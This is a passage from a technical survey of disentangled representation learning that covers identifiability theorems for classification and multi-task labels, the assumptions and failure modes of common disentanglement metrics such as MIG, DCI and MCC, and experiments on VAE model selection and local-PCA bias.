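This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped onto a sphere. A larger $\kappa$ makes the class more compact.

The model applies to DIET, an instance discrimination method that needs no class labels. DIET gives every training image its own label, makes altered copies of the image, and trains a classifier to identify which image each copy came from. The model assumes that copies of any two images from the same class have the same distribution. The best classifier therefore cannot distinguish those images and gives them the same weight vector. Ordinary classification is the special case in which each image's label is its class, and it doesn't require the assumption about copies.

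Write $h(z) = r(g(z))$ for the representation as a function of the true factors. The proof for ordinary classification then comes down to four steps:

1. At the minimum of the cross-entropy, the predicted probability of each class equals its true probability given the image.
2. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem makes the true probability of class $c$ proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c \cdot z}$. The network's is proportional to $e^{\beta w_c \cdot h(z)}$, where $\beta$ is a learned scale.
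3. Dividing the probabilities of classes $a$ and $b$ and taking logarithms gives
$$\beta\,(w_a - w_b)\cdot h(z) = \kappa\,(v_a - v_b)\cdot z.$$
4. With $d$ coordinates and $d$ linearly independent differences between class centres, these equations have the form $\beta W h(z) = \kappa V z$, where $V$ is invertible. $W$ must then be invertible too, since otherwise the left side could not reach every direction that the right side does. So $h(z) = (\kappa/\beta)\, W^{-1} V z$, which is linear.

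The theorem therefore assumes the following:

- The factors are continuous, lie on a unit sphere and scatter around each class centre as described, with the same $\kappa$ for every class.
- The classes are equally common. (Otherwise each log-ratio gains a constant, which a bias term in the last layer can absorb.)
- There are at least $d+1$ classes, and the differences between their centres span all $d$ directions.
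- The mixing function is continuous and never maps different factor values to the same image.
- The encoder is continuous and flexible enough, the last layer is linear, and training reaches the global minimum on unlimited data.

The unit sphere is an awkward choice for factors such as size, colour and position because their squared values would have to add up to one. An object of size 1 would therefore need a colour and position of 0.

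Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data, using an invertible network as the mixing function. They measured the share of the variance in the true factors that a linear map from the learned representation could explain, averaged over five random seeds:

| Coordinates | Classes | Distribution within a class | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
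| 10 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 10 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | Normal | 99.6% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 85.4% |

The last two rows both break the assumption about the distribution, and the third step of the proof explains why they differ. The log-ratio is still linear in the factors for normal distributions with equal variances, but for Laplace distributions it stops changing with a factor once that factor lies beyond both class centres, so the label gives no further information about it.

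Recovery also barely declined when they replaced up to 80% of the labels with random ones. Such noise adds the same amount to every class's probability, which shrinks the ratios between those probabilities unevenly, so their argument that it should leave the network's optimal outputs unchanged isn't quite right. The result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

### Labels that the factors cause

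In the cluster model, the class comes first and the factors follow, as when someone decides to write a 7 and then writes it. Annotators usually work the other way round and choose a label after looking at the picture. Ahuja and colleagues study this second case, with $k$ tasks whose labels depend on weighted sums of the factors:

$$y = \Gamma z + n.$$

For yes-or-no tasks, each weighted sum instead sets the probability of a yes. The earlier theorems for auxiliary variables do not apply, because the factors are not independent given the label. For example, if the label is size + colour, larger squares must have lower colour values than smaller squares with the same label.

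Suppose there are as many tasks as factors, such as three tasks for size, colour and position, and $\Gamma$ is invertible. The best network satisfies $\Theta\, r(x) = \Gamma z$, where $\Theta$ is its last layer. If $\Theta$ is also invertible, the representation $r(x) = \Theta^{-1}\Gamma z$ is linear in the factors. Ahuja and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian. Requiring the learned coordinates to be independent then recovers the factors up to order and scale, as in linear ICA.

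Even one task can provably be enough to recover the factors, but under much stronger conditions. The factors must all have the same distribution after each is multiplied by its weight in the label. The logarithm of that distribution's density must be a polynomial whose degree grows at least in proportion to the number of factors. The learner must also search within a restricted class of functions.

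The experiments used a simpler two-step method that trains the network normally and then applies linear ICA to its representation. They had 16, 24 or 50 binary factors, and the number of tasks ranged from half the number of factors to the same number. When the labels were numerical, the ICA output matched individual factors much better than the original representation did. With yes-or-no labels, the gains were smaller, and there were none with 50 factors or with 24 factors and 12 tasks. Ahuja and colleagues attribute these weaker results to networks that did not reach the best possible predictions. The theorem for the two-step method requires as many tasks as factors, so it does not cover the successes with fewer tasks.

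Other work also suggests that training on several tasks helps. Vafidis and Bhargava (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove that if the class boundaries are flat in factor space, a system that classifies noisy evidence optimally on enough tasks must implicitly represent the underlying factors. Intuitively, the right level of confidence in each classification depends on the distance from that boundary, and enough distances determine a point in factor space. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) found that sharing layers between tasks seemed to encourage disentanglement in experiments on synthetic data sets.

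### Linear recovery and disentanglement

Most of these theorems guarantee recovery only up to a linear map, which still allows blends such as size + colour and size − colour. Let size and colour be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and scale the two blends so that they amount to a 45-degree rotation:

$$r_1 = \frac{\text{size} + \text{colour}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{\text{size} - \text{colour}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

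| Size | Colour | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A linear probe trained on labels for size and colour can undo the rotation and recover both factors exactly. But each coordinate's correlation with each factor is only 0.71 in absolute value, so no single coordinate isolates either factor.

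Classification does not favour a representation over a rotated copy of it, because rotating the last layer's weight vectors in the same way leaves every prediction unchanged. *DSReg* (2026) makes the same point about linear identifiability in general. As a remedy, it proposes looking at how the observations depend on the estimated factors, which is intended to work even for Gaussian factors.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that classification can align single coordinates with single factors under further conditions. The factors must be non-negative, with independent exponential distributions within each class, and the spread of these distributions must satisfy a balance condition across classes. The network must have exactly as many coordinates as there are factors, and its outputs must be non-negative. It must also have the smallest average squared activity among the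 networks with the lowest cross-entropy, with the variance of each coordinate held fixed.

The 45-degree rotation fails the condition on negative values because it sends (0, 1) to (0.71, −0.71). Requiring low activity discourages the remaining blends because they have a higher average square. For example, if size and colour each have mean 1 and variance 1, a coordinate equal to size has an average square of 2. The blend (size + colour)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of 1.41, so its average square is 3.

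In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, every version of the network recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear map. Individual coordinates aligned with individual factors only when the factors followed the non-negative model and the network's outputs were also non-negative, and even then only after long training.

### Do real class labels meet the assumptions?

Real labels often ignore some factors. Zhou and Klindt prove a version of the linear theorem that makes this explicit and holds whether the labels or the factors come first. It assumes that the class probabilities depend on the factors through $W^*z$, where $W^*$ has one row of weights per class. After subtracting the average row, let $n'$ be the rank of $W^*$, which is the number of independent directions in factor space that affect the class. If the representation has at least $n'$ coordinates, every optimal encoder has the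 form

$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z),$$

where $A$ has rank $n'$ and the last layer ignores $\nu(z)$. The labels determine the first term up to a linear map, but the second can be anything. With fewer than $n'$ coordinates, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In simulations with $n' = 8$, nonlinear encoders fitted the class probabilities better than linear ones when they had two, four or six coordinates, but both fitted almost perfectly with eight or ten.

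With $K$ classes, $n'$ is at most $K - 1$, so the three shapes in dSprites can determine at most two directions. Position isn't one of them, because every shape appears equally often at every position. If most factors are zero in any one image, the factors may still be recoverable from fewer directions than factors. Zhou and Klindt prove this for suitable weights using compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements.

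Reizinger and colleagues nevertheless found that networks trained to predict only the object's category in the benchmark collections retained a good deal of information about other factors. They measured the correlation between true factor values and linear predictions, leaving out periodic factors such as full rotations:

| Collection and factor | From raw pixels | From a trained convolutional network |
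|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| dSprites, scale | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Shapes3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| MPI3D photographs, horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| SmallNORB, elevation | 0.15 | 0.79 |

They present these results as support for the theorem, but the theorem cannot explain why a shape classifier keeps position in dSprites, because a network that discarded position could fit the shape labels equally well. The architecture probably helps, since convolutional networks preserve much of an image's spatial layout. The comparison doesn't include an untrained network, so we can't tell how much the class labels contributed.

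Another problem is that many real labels are close to certain. The proof relies on exact log-ratios between class probabilities, and a clear photograph of a dog gives almost no information about them. A log-ratio of 10 between two classes corresponds to a probability of 0.99995 and a log-ratio of 12 to 0.999994, so confusing the two hardly changes the cross-entropy. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) uses this effect to construct models whose predictions become arbitrarily close as their confidence grows, while their representations can remain dissimilar. The same effect may explain why recovery fell to 65.5% for the most compact classes in the simulations. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that when classes are easy to separate, training can stall near the minimum when the model has learned only coarse features. If a label follows a strict rule,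 such as whether a square fits through a slot, the true log-ratios are infinite and the proof does not apply.

Classes can also differ in how much they vary. Photographs of dogs, for example, probably vary more than photographs of one breed. If the factors are normally distributed with a different variance in each class, the log-ratios contain squared factors, and a representation that is linear in the factors is no longer optimal.

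For ordinary photographs, the evidence comes from ImageNet-X, in which annotators marked properties such as unusual pose or brightness. Reizinger and colleagues tested two networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that linear probes could predict most of the 17 properties better than chance. For some properties, including brightness, probes on the raw pixels or on an untrained network also beat chance. Beating a 50% chance level is a much weaker result than explaining 99.8% of the variance, and they acknowledge that the annotated properties are probably not the true generative factors.

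## How recovery is scored, and what the scores miss

Reizinger and colleagues scored their networks by how well a linear probe could predict the factors, while Simon and colleagues matched each learned coordinate with one true factor. The same representation can get a perfect result on the first kind of score and a bad one on the second, so we can't compare results across experiments without knowing how the scores work. Eight scores are in common use, and the best possible result on each is 1.

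### Predicting which factor stayed fixed

The BetaVAE score, from Higgins and colleagues, uses pairs of images that share one factor. In the version that Locatello and colleagues implemented, the tester picks a factor, such as size, and generates 64 pairs of images. The two images in each pair have the same size, while the other factors vary. The absolute differences between the two images' codes, averaged over the 64 pairs, form one example. A linear classifier trains on 10,000 such examples, then predicts which factor was fixed in 5,000 new ones. If one coordinate encodes only size, its average difference is zero whenever size is fixed, which makes size easy to identify as the fixed factor.

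A code that lacks a factor can still score perfectly. If it holds size and colour but not position, for example, the classifier can infer that position was fixed when neither coordinate has a difference near zero. The FactorVAE score, which Kim and Mnih proposed in 2018, avoids this problem. It takes 64 images that share one factor value, finds the coordinate that varies least relative to its usual variance, and predicts the factor from that coordinate's index alone. When position is fixed, the least variable coordinate is size or colour roughly at random, so the prediction is usually wrong. Both scores test for what Shu and colleagues call consistency.

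### Scores from a table of factors and coordinates

Four other scores start from a table of how strongly each coordinate is related to each factor. The mutual information gap (MIG) fills the table with mutual information, the number of bits that a coordinate reveals about a factor. For each of the $K$ factors, it takes the difference between the highest and second-highest entries and divides by the factor's entropy $H(z_k)$:

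$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(r_{\text{best}}; z_k) - I(r_{\text{second}}; z_k)}{H(z_k)}.$$

The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score is also the gap between the best and second-best coordinates, but it rates each coordinate by how accurately a simple linear model can predict the factor from that coordinate alone.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. A model learns to predict the factors from the whole code, and $R_{ij}$ is the importance of coordinate $i$ for predicting factor $j$. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, scale the importances so that they sum to 1 for each factor. The disentanglement score is then

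$$D = \sum_i \rho_i D_i, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}},$$

where $\rho_i$ is coordinate $i$'s share of the total importance. $D_i$ is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Completeness is the same calculation in the other direction, and it is high if each factor depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

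A small example shows how MIG and DCI disentanglement can disagree. Suppose size and colour each take four equally common values, numbered 0 to 3, so that each has an entropy of 2 bits. The first two coordinates of the code both hold the size, and the third holds the colour:

| Bits revealed about | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour | 0 | 0 | 2 |

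For size, the two highest entries are equal, so the gap is 0. For colour, the gap is (2 − 0)/2 = 1. The MIG is the average, 0.5. To calculate DCI disentanglement, we divide each row of the same table by its sum, which gives importances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for size and 0, 0 and 1 for colour. Each coordinate is important for only one factor, so $D = 1$.

In a second code, the first coordinate is 4 × size + colour and the other two are constant. Both entries in the first column become 2, and all the others are 0. Only one coordinate now carries information about each factor, so the MIG is 1. But that coordinate is equally important for both factors, so $D = 0$. MIG is therefore higher for this code, which combines both factors in one number, than for the first, which keeps them separate but stores one of them twice.

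Modularity, from Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), also scores each coordinate separately. It finds the factor with which the coordinate has the highest mutual information, averages the squared mutual information over the other factors, divides that average by the square of the highest value, and subtracts the result from 1. With two factors, a coordinate that has 2 bits of mutual information with size and 1 bit with colour scores 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75. The overall score is an unweighted average over coordinates, so a coordinate with very little information about size and none about any other factor still contributes a perfect score of 1.

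### Matching coordinates and training a read-out

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different coordinate, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average correlation:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big|\mathrm{corr}(z_i, r_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

Simon and colleagues used this score. One version uses the Pearson correlation. Another uses the Spearman correlation between ranks, which doesn't change when a coordinate is stretched in a way that preserves order.

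To compute $R^2$, researchers train a read-out, or probe, to predict each factor from the whole code. $R^2$ is the share of the factor's variance that the read-out explains on new images. The read-out is often linear, but it can also be a neural network or a set of decision trees.

### All of these scores need labels

MIG, SAP, DCI, modularity, MCC and $R^2$ require the true factor values for a sample of images. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores require images with a chosen factor held fixed, so the tester needs either the generator or a thoroughly labelled collection. If developers use one of these scores to choose a method's settings, such as β, or its best run, only the method's training is unsupervised.

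The number of labels also matters. Locatello and colleagues computed each score twice and found the rankings of models fairly stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less so with 100. The review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) adds that it isn't always possible to identify and measure the factors in real data.

### How far the scores agree

In their 2019 experiments, Locatello and colleagues compared how six of the scores ranked thousands of trained models. All except modularity were correlated with one another. The correlations were strong on dSprites and two of its variants (one with coloured shapes and one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as background) and mild on the other datasets. The most strongly correlated pairs were BetaVAE with FactorVAE and MIG with DCI disentanglement, the second of which is perhaps surprising after the worked example.

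The 2020 follow-up by Locatello and colleagues helps to explain the second pair. When they applied the different formulas to the same table of factors and coordinates, MIG and SAP agreed closely with DCI completeness and less well with DCI disentanglement. This makes sense because MIG and SAP penalise spreading a factor over several coordinates, but not putting several factors in one coordinate. Most of the trained models either gave each factor its own coordinate or mixed all the factors across all the coordinates, and in both cases the two kinds of score behave similarly.

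MIG and DCI disentanglement can still rank individual models in opposite orders. On Shapes3D, a FactorVAE model had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while a DIP-VAE-I model had 0.33 and 0.94. When Locatello and colleagues varied one coordinate at a time and looked at the resulting images, the two models seemed about equally disentangled, with the second perhaps slightly better. The results also depend on how the table is filled in. For one model, object colour and size looked the most entangled when the table was filled in with importances from decision trees, but viewing angle and wall colour did when it was filled in with mutual information.

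The metrics' scores differ more on codes built by hand. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, scored a code that was a rotation of the true factors. It got 0.96 on BetaVAE, 0.40 on DCI disentanglement, 0.34 on FactorVAE and 0.17 on MIG, although its informativeness was a perfect 1. An encoder that returns the same code for every input gets almost the same FactorVAE score, 0.33. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) had already concluded from theory that the existing metrics do not reliably give disentangled representations high scores or entangled ones low scores.

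### The assumptions behind each score

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, examined when such failures occur. They computed codes directly from known factors by formula, so that no failure could be due to poor training. They concentrated on MCC, $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement, which were the main scores in 25, nine and two, respectively, of 62 recent papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning. The assumptions they identified are roughly these:

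| Score | About the data | About the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | The factors are uncorrelated, and there are many samples | Each factor has one coordinate, and none is missing |
| $R^2$ with a linear read-out | No factor is a nonlinear function of the others | The factors are a linear function of the code |
| DCI disentanglement | No factor determines another | The code has about as many coordinates as there are factors |

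Correlated factors can produce a false positive for MCC. Let size and colour have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the code consist of size + ε × colour and ε × size + colour, with ε between 0 and 1. The MCC is then

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

With ε = 0.5, the MCC is 0.89 for uncorrelated factors and 0.99 when $\rho = 0.9$, although the encoder is equally entangled in both cases. Strong correlation raises the MCC of most linear blends, but it can also lower it. For size + colour and size − colour, the MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 when $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.9, because the difference between two similar quantities is only weakly correlated with either. Joshi and colleagues therefore overgeneralise when they state that the MCC of a linear blend approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1.

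MCC also doesn't penalise missing factors when it is averaged only over matched pairs. In one experiment, a code that kept one factor out of ten still got an MCC of 1, while $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of factors kept. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement ($D$) stays at 1 when factors are missing, but in their experiment it fell. The discrepancy may come from how the importances are scaled. Suppose a code's only coordinate encodes size, and colour is missing. If the importances are left unscaled, colour contributes nothing and $D$ is 1, but if colour's importances must sum to 1, they all go to that coordinate and $D$ is 0.

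DCI disentanglement can give a false negative, scoring a perfect encoder below 1. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit in which temperature determines resistance. If each quantity has its own coordinate, decision trees can predict resistance from either one. The importance then spreads over both coordinates, which lowers the score.

$R^2$ has a similar problem with voltage, which is current times resistance. A code that holds current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage, but a linear read-out cannot multiply them, and in the experiments the nonlinear read-out also failed to. The score therefore dropped as if the code had lost an independent factor. A linear read-out can also give too low a score when a code rescales a factor nonlinearly. If size follows a standard Gaussian distribution and a coordinate holds its cube, the linear $R^2$ is only 0.6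 and the Pearson MCC is 0.77. Many theorems would count this as full coordinate-wise recovery, and the Spearman MCC correctly gives 1.

When a code has more coordinates than factors, MCC can be too low and DCI disentanglement too high. If a code stores an angle as a sine and a cosine, as the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues did with rotation, neither coordinate alone correlates perfectly with the angle. MCC was about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor and about 0.65 with ten, even though the factors remained fully recoverable. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1 for these codes. But for codes that blended all the factors linearly, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten, which is a false positive.

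Finally, MCC can be high by chance, because it picks the best of many correlations. For a code of pure noise, Joshi and colleagues estimate an MCC of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

with $m$ coordinates and $n$ samples, if there are many more coordinates than factors. In their experiments, noise scored as high as 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples. They conclude that the ratio $m/n$ governs the problem and that MCC is unreliable when it exceeds about 0.1. Their formula doesn't support this, since it gives 0.48 for 10 coordinates and 20 samples but only 0.08 for 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 samples, with the same ratio. The main danger is a small sample. Their practical advice avoids the question altogether: score a random code of the same size on the same number of samples, and report the result alongside the real one.

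### Why a flexible read-out can score perfectly on an entangled code

If a code is an invertible function of the factors, a read-out flexible enough to undo that function will get an $R^2$ of 1, however badly the code mixes them. For example, a linear read-out can recover size and colour exactly from a code whose two coordinates are size + colour and size − colour. DCI disentanglement also trains a read-out, but it scores the code by how much each coordinate contributes to predicting each factor. If size and colour are independent and have equal variance, each coordinate in the example contributes equally to predicting both, so the disentanglement score is 0.

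Eastwood and colleagues measured this on the real photographs in MPI3D, using neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) as read-outs:

| Code | Informativeness, neural network | Disentanglement, neural network | Disentanglement, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors plus noise | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Linear mixture of the true factors | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| β-VAE | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
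| Raw pixels | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.84 |

The noisy factors are the least informative code and the most disentangled. The raw pixels are almost perfectly informative, so high informativeness with a flexible read-out is not evidence that the encoder has done anything useful. More worryingly, the pixels also score higher than the β-VAE on disentanglement, 0.84 to 0.39, when the read-out is a random forest. One likely reason is that a tree can use one pixel for the background colour and others for the arm. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that DCI can score codes with many coordinates too highly.

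We learn more from a read-out's score when the read-out is restricted. Eastwood and colleagues add a score called explicitness, which is high if a read-out needs little capacity to reach its best accuracy. If the smallest read-out is linear, perfect informativeness and explicitness imply recovery up to a linear map. Perfect disentanglement, completeness and informativeness imply coordinate-wise recovery, provided the code has as many coordinates as there are factors and an importance of zero means the read-out ignores the coordinate.

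Which of these scores matters depends on how the representation will be used. Across 30 autoencoder representations, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the average performance of linear models on 14 further tasks, while disentanglement correlated much more weakly. But seven of those tasks involved predicting weighted sums of the factors, and the other seven involved predicting whether a factor was above its median. A linear model can do both equally well from a rotated code. Someone who wants to change an object's size by adjusting one coordinate would need the disentanglement score.

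## Experiments with unlabelled data only

The impossibility theorem leaves open how well particular networks do on particular images. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on unlabelled images and used labels only to score the results.

### The 12,000-model study

The study compared six versions of the VAE, each with a different penalty on the code:

- **β-VAE** multiplies the KL term by a constant β.
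- **AnnealedVAE** penalises the gap between the KL term and a target that rises from zero during training, so that the code can take in one factor at a time, starting with the one that helps reconstruction most.
- **FactorVAE** penalises the total correlation, which measures how far the coordinates are from independent, and estimates it with a second network that learns to tell real codes from codes with coordinates shuffled between images.
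- **β-TCVAE** penalises the same quantity but estimates it directly from each batch of images.
- **DIP-VAE-I** penalises correlations between the coordinates of the encoder's mean.
- **DIP-VAE-II** penalises correlations between the coordinates of codes sampled from the encoder.

Locatello and colleagues trained each method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 runs. The data sets were Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D, dSprites and three variants of dSprites (coloured, *Scream* and one with noisy backgrounds). They chose the strengths in advance and gave every method the same network, optimiser and batch size. Repeating the experiment would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor.

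As the penalties were strengthened, the coordinates of the sampled codes mostly became less dependent, as intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and the coordinates of the mean generally became more dependent, except in DIP-VAE-I. This can happen because sampling noise hides dependence between the means. For example, if two coordinates both have a mean of 0.1 × size, and size has variance 1, their means are perfectly correlated. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate reduces the correlation to about 0.01.

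No method was consistently better than the others. On average over the data sets, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and the objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The other 41% came from the random seed, and a lucky seed often made up for a poorly chosen strength. These percentages depend on which strengths were tested, and the seed's share would have been larger if the experiment had covered only a narrow range around the best values. Even so, the seed affected the scores enough to make the result of training a single model unreliable.

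### Choosing a model without labels

Someone with only unlabelled images has to choose a strength and a seed as well as a method. Locatello and colleagues tested whether settings that worked well in one case would work in another. They picked the settings with the highest score for one seed, data set and score, trained a model with those settings from another seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 trials in which the first model did at least as well:

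| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A useless rule would succeed about half the time. The 80.7% shows that tuning works, but it requires labels for the same images. The right-hand column gives the relevant figures when those labels are unavailable. Good strengths transferred between dSprites and its coloured version, but not between the other data sets, and knowing a good strength doesn't help identify a good seed.

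Locatello and colleagues also tried four quantities that don't require labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the VAE's lower bound on the log-probability, and the total correlation. None was consistently related to the disentanglement scores. They reached the same conclusion in their 2020 follow-up, which covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets.

Researchers also hoped that disentangled representations would reduce the number of labels needed for later tasks. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained decision trees to predict the factors from each representation, and divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The ratio does not measure how accurate the predictions are, so a representation that gives 30% accuracy with either number of labels gets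 a perfect 1. Locatello and colleagues also caution that their models rarely disentangled the factors reliably, which makes them a poor test of the benefits of disentanglement.

### Why some runs succeed

Some runs did separate the factors well, even though the Gaussian prior doesn't favour a code over a rotated copy of it. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced this success to a restriction that most researchers adopt for convenience. For each image, the encoder outputs one standard deviation per coordinate and no correlations between coordinates (a diagonal covariance matrix), so the distribution of possible codes can stretch only along the coordinate axes.

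Their worked example is a decoder that turns a code with two coordinates into three pixels:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (4x + y,\; -3x + y,\; 5x - y).$$

If the encoder adds independent noise with standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, the expected squared error in the pixels is

$$(4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + (1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2.$$

When both standard deviations are small, the KL term depends on them almost entirely through the logarithm of their product. A given KL penalty therefore fixes $\sigma_x\sigma_y$, and the encoder can only vary how it divides precision between $x$ and $y$. The error is smallest when it encodes $x$ more precisely, because $x$ affects the pixels more. This minimum is $2\sqrt{50 \times 3}\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$, or about $24.5\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$.

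If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the images without noise stay the same. But both coordinates now have a large effect on the pixels, so the encoder must represent both precisely, and the smallest error rises to 52.4 times the product. Training therefore favours the unrotated code. The best rotation makes the effects of the two coordinates exactly perpendicular, which lowers the figure to about 23.2.

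The same reasoning works with more coordinates. The smallest error depends on the product of the lengths of the columns of the decoder's Jacobian. Rotating the code doesn't change the volume of the box that these columns span, so, as with the penalty of Gresele and colleagues, the product is smallest when the columns are at right angles. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the columns are at right angles at every minimum of a simplified problem, which holds the noiseless reconstructions fixed and lets the code rotate separately around each image. In effect, the VAE performs principal component analysis on the small neighbourhood around each image.

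This bias helps if the true factors have perpendicular effects on the pixels, which several of the identifiability theorems assume. It also helps if the effects differ in size. Moving a square horizontally changes the image as much as moving it vertically, so the two diagonal directions are also perpendicular, and the bias does not favour the horizontal and vertical axes over the diagonals.

To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder use a full covariance matrix, so that the distribution of codes for each image no longer had to line up with the latent axes. On dSprites, a variant of MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder without noise. The decoder's Jacobian also became almost as far from orthogonal as that of a random decoder. Among β-VAE runs on dSprites, those with more orthogonal decoders tended to score higher.

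Simon and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026. They replaced the diagonal Gaussian encoder of a β-VAE with a normalizing flow, which can represent more complicated distributions, and kept the pressure towards independent coordinates. Over ten seeds, average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. A flow may also be harder to train, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that orthogonality is responsible. But the two experiments removed the restriction in different ways and had the same result, which makes that explanation much more likely.

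### Small changes to the images can remove the benefit

If VAEs succeed because the factors line up with local principal directions, changing those directions should make them fail. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested this by altering the images slightly while leaving their factors alone:

1. They trained β-VAEs from many seeds and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled one.
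2. They trained another network to add a small pattern to each image, which made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
3. They trained new models from scratch on the altered images.

The pattern depended only on the image's factor values and could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D. As a control, they added random noise with the same limits. The average MIG over ten seeds on Shapes3D was:

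| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Permutation-contrastive learning | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The last two methods also use time order. Permutation-contrastive learning is not a VAE, and the altered images did not lower its score. SlowVAE's score fell sharply, even though its model has an identifiability theorem. SlowVAE seems to have relied more on the local structure of the images than on the theorem's assumption about time.

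The results on dSprites are less clear. The β-VAE's MIG fell from 0.23 to 0.07 on the altered images, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14. Random noise hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noise obscures factors that change few pixels, such as orientation.

Further experiments on Shapes3D varied the penalty strength. Much stronger penalties led to some recovery of the factors, but only once the model had switched off so many coordinates that it could no longer represent all of them.

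The patterns were designed to cause failure, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary photographs would cause it. But it does show that a high score on Shapes3D is weak evidence that a VAE would recover the factors of other images, even images with the same factors.

### Selecting runs that agree with one another

The local-PCA explanation also led to a way to choose models without labels. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) reasoned that if the data favour one set of axes, successful runs should all find those axes, up to order and sign, while failed runs should be entangled in different ways. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), therefore scores a run highly if its coordinates match those of other runs one to one.

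To compare two runs, UDR makes a table of how strongly each coordinate of one relates to each coordinate of the other. For every row and column, it divides the square of the largest entry by the sum of the entries. It then averages the results over the coordinates that carry information. A run's final score is the median over its comparisons.

Suppose one run finds size and colour and another finds colour and −size. If we measure the relations by absolute correlation, each row and column has one entry of 1 and one of 0, so the score is 1. If the second run instead finds a 45-degree rotation of size and colour, every entry is about 0.71 and the score is only 0.35. (Duan and colleagues mainly used regression weights instead of correlations, which worked slightly better.)

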